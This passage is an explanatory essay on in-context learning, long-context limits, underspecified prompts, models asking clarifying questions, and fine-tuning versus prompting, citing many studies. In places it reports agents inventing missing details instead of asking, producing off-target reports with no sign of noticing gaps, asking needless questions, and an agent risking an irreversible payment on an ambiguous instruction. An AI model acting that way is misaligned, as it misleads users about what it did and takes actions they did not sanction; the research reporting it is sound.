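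This result is compatible with the advice to choose contrasting examples, because none of the four methods selects inputs on which two candidate rules disagree, and random examples from an ordinary dataset already represent the intended task fairly well. The finding is useful to someone who has a good archive and wants more cases like those in it. It is less useful to someone whose archive contains only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, because no selection method can supply examples that the archive lacks.

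The same researchers tested how wrong examples in a long prompt affect performance by replacing some outputs with outputs from other demonstrations. Performance held up fairly well while less than a quarter of the examples were wrong. Beyond that it fell, especially on unfamiliar tasks such as translating English into Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia. This tolerance for wrong examples helps when the labels contain mistakes, but it could also lead a model to discount a few contrasting examples in a large set.

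Users who don't have enough examples can ask a model to write more. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 3,000 new examples per task, rate their quality and keep the better half. Adding these to the real examples raised that model's average score from 0.574 to 0.601. Synthetic examples alone did worse than the real ones.

In these tests the real examples represented the task well. If the prompt is underspecified, generating more examples could make the ambiguity worse. A model given only praise for films labelled 1 and criticism of restaurants labelled 0 might generate 1,500 more examples of the same two kinds. If it also generated praise for restaurants, it would have to guess the labels based on its own bias, and the user would then be giving those guesses back to the model as evidence of what the task is.

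### Where longer prompts stop helping

A model that accepts a million tokens doesn't necessarily use them well. Mai and Attia (2025) make this point in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford comparison of models, and note that earlier long-context models failed even to find a single fact planted in a long text.

Zou and colleagues measured how performance changed with prompt length for 12 models released in 2024 or shortly before. They separated five tasks with a high lookup ratio from 11 tasks with a ratio near 1, including mathematics, science questions and summarisation. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

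| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | lookup | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | other | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | lookup | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| | other | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | lookup | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| | other | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | lookup | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
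| | other | 40.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

On the lookup tasks, scores rose by 28 points or more between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. On the other tasks, the same increase in length added 3 points or less, and two models' scores fell sharply at 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B began to repeat itself in a loop and to make mistakes in calculations it had got right in shorter prompts. For example, it counted 42 ways to choose two things from nine, when there are 36. Zou and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too few very long texts in the later stages of its training.

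They call the second group "all-sample" tasks because they think a model must understand all the examples to do well, but a ratio near 1 doesn't quite show that. The ratio would also be near 1 if the model ignored the examples and relied on what it already knew, and the researchers found that some of these tasks gained little from additional examples. Either way, these models learned very little from the extra examples on tasks where lookup doesn't help.

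*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* found that performance generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than about a quarter of the model's context window, which is about 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 500,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a dataset ran out, the researchers repeated its examples to fill the space, so the decline doesn't prove that new examples would have hurt. Still, repeated examples contain no new information, and a model that handled long prompts well should have done no worse with them.

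Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for translation in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*. They tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both with windows of a million tokens, on Javanese and Sundanese. The researchers repeatedly doubled the material in the prompt, from 128 tokens to about a million. Gains levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Quality dropped when the prompt filled half or more of the window, sometimes to below what the model achieved with no examples.

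Of the kinds of material tested, sentences paired with their translations helped most, and ordinary web text in the target language helped least. But a set of general instructions and answers written in Javanese or Sundanese did about as well as at least one of the two sets of translated pairs, even though it contained no translations. The models may have needed exposure to the language more than demonstrations of the task.

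These results come from older or smaller models. The leading models of 2026 handle long prompts better, but looking up information still seems easier for them than combining it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 on a test of picking out one of eight similar passages in a long conversation, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that collects benchmark scores. The same model scored 45.4 on a test of tracing connections through a network described in more than 128,000 tokens. The two tests aren't on a common scale, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

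### Learning rules found only in the prompt

All the tasks so far are of a familiar type. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CL-bench to test whether models could learn something new from a prompt. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that was unlikely to have been in a model's training data, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone service. Each set came with several tasks, 1,899 in all. A model tested without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which shows that they depend on it.

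The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In one failure, a user told Gemini 3 Pro to launch a drone with a command that would bypass the safety checks. The model correctly identified the command as nonexistent, but it left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

These results look worse than they might otherwise because an answer has to meet every one of a task's criteria, which number 16.6 on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The score of 23.7% is therefore compatible with answers that are mostly right, though a single omission, such as a missing airspace request for a drone operator, might still matter.

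Most of the material states its rules outright. One category, about a tenth of the tasks, is closer to learning from demonstrations, because the model must find patterns in data or work within a simulated environment. Models scored about 12% on this category, their lowest average. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring a law is harder for models than applying one they have been given.

Inferring a law from data isn't always harder, though. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. Experiments may be easier because the experimenter varies one factor at a time, much as a careful user varies topic and sentiment separately. Observational records are more like a pile of past cases, where features tend to occur together.

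A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), replaces manuals and legal codes with material from daily life, such as group chats, notes and exercise logs. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the 405 tasks. GPT-5.4's score rose to about 77% when the researchers counted a task as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the criteria. One task asked for the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. GPT-5.4 correctly identified convenience stores but got the monthly totals wrong.

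Personal tracking records were the hardest material, and no model solved more than 10.4% of the tasks based on them. A typical task gives the model workout logs from before and after an injury and asks which muscles were most affected. The answer depends on a trend across many entries, so finding the most relevant entry isn't enough.

On CL-bench, every model did worse as the input grew longer. But on *CL-bench Life*, models that reasoned before answering showed no consistent decline, and GPT-5.4 did best on material of more than 32,000 tokens. When it failed on that benchmark, it misused information from the prompt about twice as often as it overlooked it. For this model, at least, fitting the material into the context window and finding the relevant parts were no longer the main difficulties.

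Both sets of scores predate the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Even the older models tested solved some tasks about legal systems that an expert had invented, though not reliably. Those successes fit the suggestion by Xie and colleagues that a model can recombine familiar parts.

### The cost of a long prompt

A user pays for the demonstrations each time the model processes them. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, gave GPT-5.5's price as $5 per million input tokens. The table shows the cost of the demonstrations at that rate, excluding the new input and the answer.

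| Demonstrations | Tokens | Cost per answer | Cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 25 tokens | 400 | $0.002 | $20 |
| 2,995 of 25 tokens | 74,875 | $0.37 | $3,744 |
| 2,995 of 168 tokens | 503,160 | $2.52 | $25,158 |

*Caching* reduces computation by processing the demonstrations once, storing the result and reusing it for later inputs. This works only if the demonstrations stay the same, which is a good reason to use one fixed random set instead of picking new examples for each input. Even with caching, the model has to draw on a long stored text for every answer. Bertsch and colleagues therefore suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be better than prompting with 1,000 when the amount of computation per answer is important.

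Somebody also has to label the examples. At 20 seconds each, labeling 2,995 short reviews takes more than 16 hours, whereas a prompt with only a few examples can be written in minutes.

A long prompt can still be worth the money. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. In-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, with an average reward of 0.196 at an average cost of $30.43. In-context learning with GPT-5.4 ranked second, with 0.189 for $18.39. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.185 with Sonnet 4.6 and cost $38.60.

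### Long documents and one-sided archives

The 2023 argument starts from the claim that a context window fits only a small number of examples, which is no longer true when inputs are short. For example, a user who sorts customer messages can fit more examples in the window than they are likely to have.

For long documents, larger context windows have raised the number of usable examples much less than their size suggests. A 10,000-word contract takes about 13,300 tokens, so a window of a million tokens holds 75 of them. If accuracy starts to fall when the prompt takes up a quarter of the window, only about 18 contracts fit before that point. That is close to the 16 demonstrations that Si and colleagues had in mind.

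The second step, that the examples leave the task underspecified, now depends mostly on what the archive contains. A user with 3,000 labelled reviews can check this before pasting them in by counting how many fall into each of the four combinations of topic and sentiment. If 40 are panned films and 30 are praised restaurants, those 70 are better evidence of which rule the user means than the other 2,930. A prompt built from those 70 and a few ordinary cases would cost less to run than one containing the full archive, and would probably convey the rule better.

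If there are no examples of either combination, more space in the context window won't help. The user has to write the missing examples or state the rule, but first the user or the model has to detect that something is missing.

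## Finding out what the user left unsaid

An instruction can fill only the gaps the user has noticed. A user who sees that their example reviews fit both a topic rule and a sentiment rule can say in one sentence that they mean topic. But a request for travel advice or a research report leaves dozens of smaller choices open, and people often realize what they wanted only when they read a result that lacks it. The model has to guess those requirements or ask about them.

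### Requirements that users omit

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers using a *research agent*, a system that searches the web and the scholarly literature and writes a report with citations. The participants reworded a query whenever the report fell short of their expectations. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first queries, 45% lacked some limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Three people are a small sample, but they left these things out even when asking about their own research.

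People can also state a rule that doesn't match their own judgments. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe which email addresses a program should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4 predicted people's later judgments slightly worse with these written descriptions than without them, though the difference could be due to chance.

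Nobody can list everything a user left unsaid. A prompt that doesn't mention the weather fits both a rule that includes weather warnings and one that leaves them out. Twenty unstated yes-or-no choices like this allow $2^{20}$, or about a million, different tasks.

### How well models guess

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how models fill such gaps. The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and automatic checkers recorded how often answers from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met each requirement, stated or not.

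In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning about bad weather (22.9%). Developers seem to be poor judges of what a prompt needs to include, because models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told to.

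The guesses were unstable when the prompt or the model changed. Rewording the rest of the prompt changed how often a model met a requirement, and the change was more than twice as large for unstated requirements as for stated ones. When Yang and colleagues switched to another version of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. A developer who hadn't asked for skimmable text would have had no reason to test for it.

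Reading a few outputs doesn't reliably reveal the requirements a user left unsaid either. Suppose one such requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model violates it on half of those, and the developer notices every violation. Then one output in ten reveals the requirement, and the developer must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of discovering it. If the developer notices only half the violations, the number rises to 59. The arithmetic is the same as for separating two rules with random examples.

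Writing down every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models meet requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. If misses were independent, a model that met each requirement 85% of the time would satisfy all 19 in fewer than 5% of its answers. Some requirements conflicted with others, but the models also met many non-conflicting ones less often. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%.

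An automatic search that kept only the most useful requirements raised average performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the search drops requirements the model already meets, and unstated requirements are the most likely to fail after a model update. A developer who shortens a prompt this way has to keep the full list and recheck it whenever the model changes. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but a longer list doesn't help with a requirement nobody has thought of.

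### What makes a question worth asking

The model can also ask. The standard way to value a question is by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write this *expected information gain* as

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\big].$$

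Here $G$ is the user's goal, $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that equals $\log_2 n$ *bits* when there are $n$ equally likely goals.

Suppose a user's examples are positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The label 1 could mean that a review is about a film, that it is positive, that it is both, or that it is at least one of the two. If the model assigns equal probability to these four rules, it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which one the user meant.

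| Question to the user | Rules that imply "yes" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Should a praised film get a 1? | all four | 0 bits |
| Should a panned film get a 1? | film; either | 1 bit |
| Should a praised restaurant get a 1? | positive; either | 1 bit |
| Must a review be both about a film and positive to get a 1? | both | 0.81 bits |

The second question splits the four rules evenly, so either answer leaves two rules and reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. The last question separates one rule from the other three. The answer is yes one time in four, which leaves no uncertainty; otherwise three rules remain, with $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is $0.75 \times 1.58 = 1.19$ bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits.

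Together, the user's answers about a panned film and a praised restaurant identify the rule, as the same two examples would in a prompt. But here the model comes up with the inputs, so the user only has to label them.

Bits don't measure how much the user benefits. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question $a$, after a conversation $h$, by how much it should improve the result:

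$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

The first term is the value of the best result $y$ the model can expect to produce once it has the answer $o$, and the second is the value of the best it can do now. If the right rule is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing among four rules is worth 0.25. One question raises the expected value to 0.5, whether it splits the rules evenly or isolates one. The even split is better over two rounds, because a second good question then raises the value to 1, compared with 0.75 if the first question isolated one rule.

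A question is worth asking only if this value outweighs the burden on the user. That depends heavily on how many times the user will apply the rule. A minute spent on a question is a lot of time if the user has one review to process, but trivial if they have 10,000.

The calculation also depends on the model's prior. Suppose a model gives the sentiment rule a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%. The question about a panned film then yields only 0.14 bits and raises the expected value from 0.97 to 0.98. The bias that makes the model mislabel the reviews also makes a question appear to have little value, even if the user means topic.

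### Letting the model interview the user

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a person's preferences by interviewing them. They recruited 388 people and had GPT-4 question some of them for up to five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses are valid. GPT-4 either asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

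Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the subject of stolen bread. The other kinds of question did better in some comparisons and worse in others. Participants generally found the interview no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

GPT-4 asked these questions because its prompt told it to. Most people who type a request give no such instruction.

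### Which models ask without being told

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones. When the same models were asked to answer the questions, none requested clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

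The title overstates how much the models knew, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. They were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. But earlier work supports the same conclusion. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises one test in which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that grew as a conversation went on, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

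More recent models differ widely. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks that agents could usually complete or at least make good progress on, and removed one or two pieces of information from each request, such as a threshold or a file name. The agents attempted the resulting 285 incomplete tasks with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, played by another model. The table gives results for two of the three sets of tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

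| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Solved without, then with, a user | Code repair: runs with a question | Solved without, then with, a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

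Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models too few. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judging model also flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any. On code repair, however, asking readily raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, while the models that rarely asked barely improved. Because the researchers did not assign a penalty for interrupting the user, we can't tell from their results whether GPT-5.2 asked too often.

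Users can influence how often a model asks questions. When told in the prompt that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 runs. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266, and the additional questions raised its average progress through the tasks by about 9 percentage points. The user's wording also matters. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas leaving the detail out altogether could make the gap easier for them to notice.

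Research agents did much worse at noticing omissions. Wen and colleagues studied what the junior researchers had left out, then removed the same kinds of information from three sets of existing research questions. The next table shows results for one set, ResearchQA, with any scope, technical terms and preferences removed. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the report answers the complete question.

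| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, incomplete question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Some of this loss was unavoidable, since an agent can't answer the complete question if it never sees it. But the agents could have asked what was missing, and in most runs they didn't. Their citations were as accurate as before, so nothing in the report would alert the reader to the problem. One question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

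### Training models to ask better questions

Several groups have trained models to ask users questions. They have to decide which questions to reward, and their results suggest that how good a question looks is a poor basis for that decision.

Deng and colleagues reward a question by how much the user's answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the true goal:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big].$$

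$G^*$ is a written statement of the goal, which the trainers know, and $L$ is its length in tokens. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero. The simulated user in training reveals a detail only when the model asks a specific question. A more helpful simulated user would have let vague questions earn the same reward.

In a test on simulated customer-service tasks, the questioner worked alongside a separate agent. Before training, the questioner, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent completed 14.9% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the 15.4% it completed with no questions at all. After training, the questioner asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8%. When the training reward was instead another model's opinion of each question, the agent completed 13.2%. These differences amount to a handful of tasks. Across five different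 agents, the method raised success by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated which missing details matter most when an agent tries to fix a reported bug. Error messages and other evidence of the failure ranked highest. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions that targeted the details that matter most, that the user could answer, and that weren't repetitive or generic. For each of 250 bugs, a simulated user with the complete bug report answered the model's questions before a separate agent started work.

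| Who asked the questions | Questions per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model solved only three more bugs than GPT-5, but it asked roughly two fewer questions per bug. About a quarter of its questions concerned the error itself, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. When the model was trained without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate dropped to 24.4%, so asking questions the user couldn't answer was almost as bad as asking none.

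Pranav M R and colleagues limited the number of questions a model could ask. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to recover the details by asking a simulated user. Allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained model 27.7%. Without asking any questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could decide for itself when to stop asking, it tended to stop too soon and recovered fewer details.

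They also tested it with 76 people, who described a photograph and then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15, before an image generator tried to reproduce the photograph. People answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the images made with the trained model's help resembled the photographs more closely. A round took about 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained model's questions were longer, and so were people's answers, which raised the total exchange from 195 words to 267. People may have stopped earlier because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or because the long questions tired them.

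### Burden, wrong answers and obliging users

The image study shows why the number of questions is an imperfect measure of burden. One question that asks for several things can take longer to answer than three short ones, and Pu and colleagues found that asking for several things at once was the most common fault in agents' questions. An agent on a long task also has to wait for the reply, and the user has to stop other work to give it.

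The user's answer may also be wrong, as it was for the participant who ruled out ".edu" addresses. If a user answers one in ten yes-or-no questions wrongly, a question that splits the possibilities evenly yields 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. Asking about a concrete case probably leads to fewer mistakes than asking for a general rule, since the participant misstated the rule but had no trouble judging an actual address.

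Most of the evidence that asking helps comes from simulated users, who are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Generally more capable models weren't reliably closer to human users.

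Careful prompting may not fix this. In tests of search assistants, *AutoSim* (2026) found that a simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Even when the simulator was shown examples of real, terse messages, a program could still easily tell its messages from those of real users.

This affects the studies of long tasks, bug reports and customer service most, because their simulated users already had the missing details. A real customer might not know the order number, or might answer a different question from the one asked, so real users would likely see smaller gains than those studies found. The interviews by Li and colleagues and the image study used real people and still found benefits, though participants in the image study could look at the right answer throughout.

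### Stating an assumption and going ahead

Instead of asking, a model can say which interpretation it has chosen and do the work. This costs the user nothing if the interpretation is right. If it is wrong and the user notices, the cost is that of doing the work again. Asking is then better only when

$$p \times R > q,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the assumption is wrong, $R$ the cost of redoing the work and $q$ the cost of answering a question that would settle the matter. Suppose a wrong draft wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes one. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, going ahead wastes half a minute on average, so the model should go ahead. At 20%, it wastes two minutes, so the model should ask.

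Showing the user a draft can also reveal requirements that no question would have uncovered. The junior researchers discovered what they had left out when they read reports that disappointed them. An agent can fill some gaps without the user's help, such as by looking in the folder for the missing file name.

The evidence on stated assumptions is less encouraging. In three of four conditions, Wen and colleagues found that reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those whose agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. Stating the assumption didn't necessarily cause the loss. They suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap is harder to fill by guessing. Still, the result shows that stating an assumption doesn't make it correct, and a user who overlooks the statement in a long report gets no benefit from it.

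The argument for going ahead fails when the work can't be undone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment. The user could want the agent to pay it, reject it or just report it. Paying is one reasonable reading, but explaining that choice afterwards doesn't bring the money back. The agent should show the user the request and ask what to do before it acts.

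For a labelling task, a user can combine the two approaches by adding a line to the prompt: "Before you start, invent three reviews that you find hard to label, tell me how you would label them, then wait." If any of the reviews pans a film or praises a restaurant, the user can correct the model's rule in a few seconds. If all three praise films or pan restaurants, the user still has to supply the awkward cases.

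## Training the model instead of prompting it

If instructions, contrasting examples and questions haven't conveyed a task, the user can fine-tune the model on examples, which changes its weights. This doesn't have the same effect as putting those examples in a prompt. A prompt supplies the text that comes just before the model's prediction, while fine-tuning changes the kind of text the model predicts in general. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict that its next text will start with 64, though if the text starts counting, the model soon predicts that the count will continue.

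Fine-tuning can use more examples than a prompt can hold, and its effect lasts. But it can't supply information that the examples lack.

### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

Many comparisons of the two methods have been uneven, giving one method more examples or the other too little training. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues gave both methods the same examples of an artificial language whose "sentences" are strings of digits generated by a grammar. The models had no earlier knowledge of the language and no instruction to misread.

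The researchers tested 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They showed each model some strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and then compared the probabilities it assigned to new grammatical strings with those it assigned to strings containing a single mistake. The score is the chance that a grammatical string gets a higher probability than a faulty one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

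Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, raised every model's score above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more. With up to 32 example strings, the most that fit in every model's context window, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew as strings were added. Prompting came close in a few models, including Mistral 7B.

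Prompting was also sensitive to the choice of symbols. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, a Qwen model's scores dropped with prompting but changed much less with fine-tuning. This is a reason to consider fine-tuning when the data is full of part numbers or in-house codes, or at least to try replacing the codes with ordinary words.

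Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the test language differed from the one the model had learned. The researchers changed between one and five of the grammar's rules. The two methods then did about equally well, and only on the language with one change did they do well. If a user's archive contains only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, fine-tuning should help the model label more reviews of those two kinds, but the result gives no reason to expect it to beat a prompt on positive restaurant reviews.

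These models had to learn a grammar from nothing. Fine-tuning may offer a smaller advantage on a familiar task such as judging sentiment, because the model has less to learn from the prompt.

### What the window holds and what the weights can store

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two methods by how many bits each saves the model in predicting an answer:

$$\Gamma = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{answer, with the examples})}{p(\text{answer, without them})}.$$

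If the examples raise the probability of the right label from 0.25 to 0.5, the gain is 1 bit. For either method, the average gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}_0 - \mathrm{dec}.$$

- $I(Q;Z)$ is the information about the answer $Q$ in the stored material $Z$. With a prompt, $Z$ is the model's internal record of the text in its window. With fine-tuning, it is the changed weights.
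- $\mathrm{KL}_0$ is the *prior repair*, the most the model can gain by correcting its general expectations, such as which labels to use. Even examples with random labels can help with this, which fits what Min and colleagues found.
- $\mathrm{dec}$ is the *decoding loss*, the amount the model loses by making poor use of what it has stored.

A prompt can provide only the information about the answer contained in the examples that fit in the context window. Fine-tuning can use all the examples, but it can store only as much as the trained weights can hold. This capacity is large when training adjusts every weight. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has room for 128 billion bits, although the new material shares this space with what the model has already learned.

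If all the examples fit in the context window, the prompt contains everything that fine-tuning could store. Fine-tuning can then beat prompting by no more than the decoding loss, which is the performance lost because the model doesn't make full use of its prompt. So if a model fine-tuned on 3,000 short reviews does better than the same model with all 3,000 in its prompt, the prompted model is using the reviews badly.

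Training and prompting also both depend on the information in the examples. Suppose the user is equally likely to want text labeled by topic or by sentiment, and every example fits both rules. The examples then give no information about which label the user wants for text praising a restaurant, so the model's average accuracy on such text can't exceed 50%, however long the prompt or the training run.

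Chlon and Huang tested these limits on a small network, with 104,194 parameters, that had learned to work out linear relationships from examples in its prompt. When all the examples fitted in the window, prompting beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. Once there were too many examples to fit, prompting stopped improving, while the gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 with 1,024. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at 128 examples when the window held 8, and at 256 when it held 16.

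That network had been trained for exactly this kind of prompt, so it used nearly all the information in it. Chlon and Huang also tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on passages that fit in its context window. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 must have lost at least that much by using its prompt poorly. Current models probably lose less, but the experiments didn't test them.

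A user can compare prompting and training by holding back some labelled examples and testing both methods on them. Each method should be taught with as many examples as the user will have in practice, because which one does better can depend on that number. In a test on predicting the air pressure around aircraft wings, a method that consulted past designs usually did better with 32 designs, but a trained network did better every time with 128. The held-back set should include examples where different interpretations of the task give different answers.

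### Conclusions that fine-tuning misses

Users often want a model to draw conclusions from what they have taught it, as well as to handle more cases like the examples. Prompting can be much better than training at this.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught invented facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both by prompting and by fine-tuning. In one dataset, the training text gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as the film the person had directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it tended to choose names that had followed descriptions in the training text, even when they were wrong.

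The gap was smaller for comparisons between made-up things, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Prompting also did better at drawing a conclusion from two statements. In a larger set of connected facts about renamed animals and objects, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because it could infer the answer from related facts. Prompting still did better overall, though it hardly helped with categories for which the text gave only one fact.

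This is compatible with the results for artificial languages, where the models had to recognise more strings of the kind they had trained on. Here, the right answer was often something the model had never been trained to produce.

Lampinen and colleagues combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a prompt, asked a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often did better than prompting. A shop that trains a model on "refunds over £200 need a manager's approval" could also add "managers approve refunds over £200" and a few worked cases. Someone has to check the additions. If the policy doesn't say whether the £200 includes delivery, the model may guess, and training would reinforce the guess.

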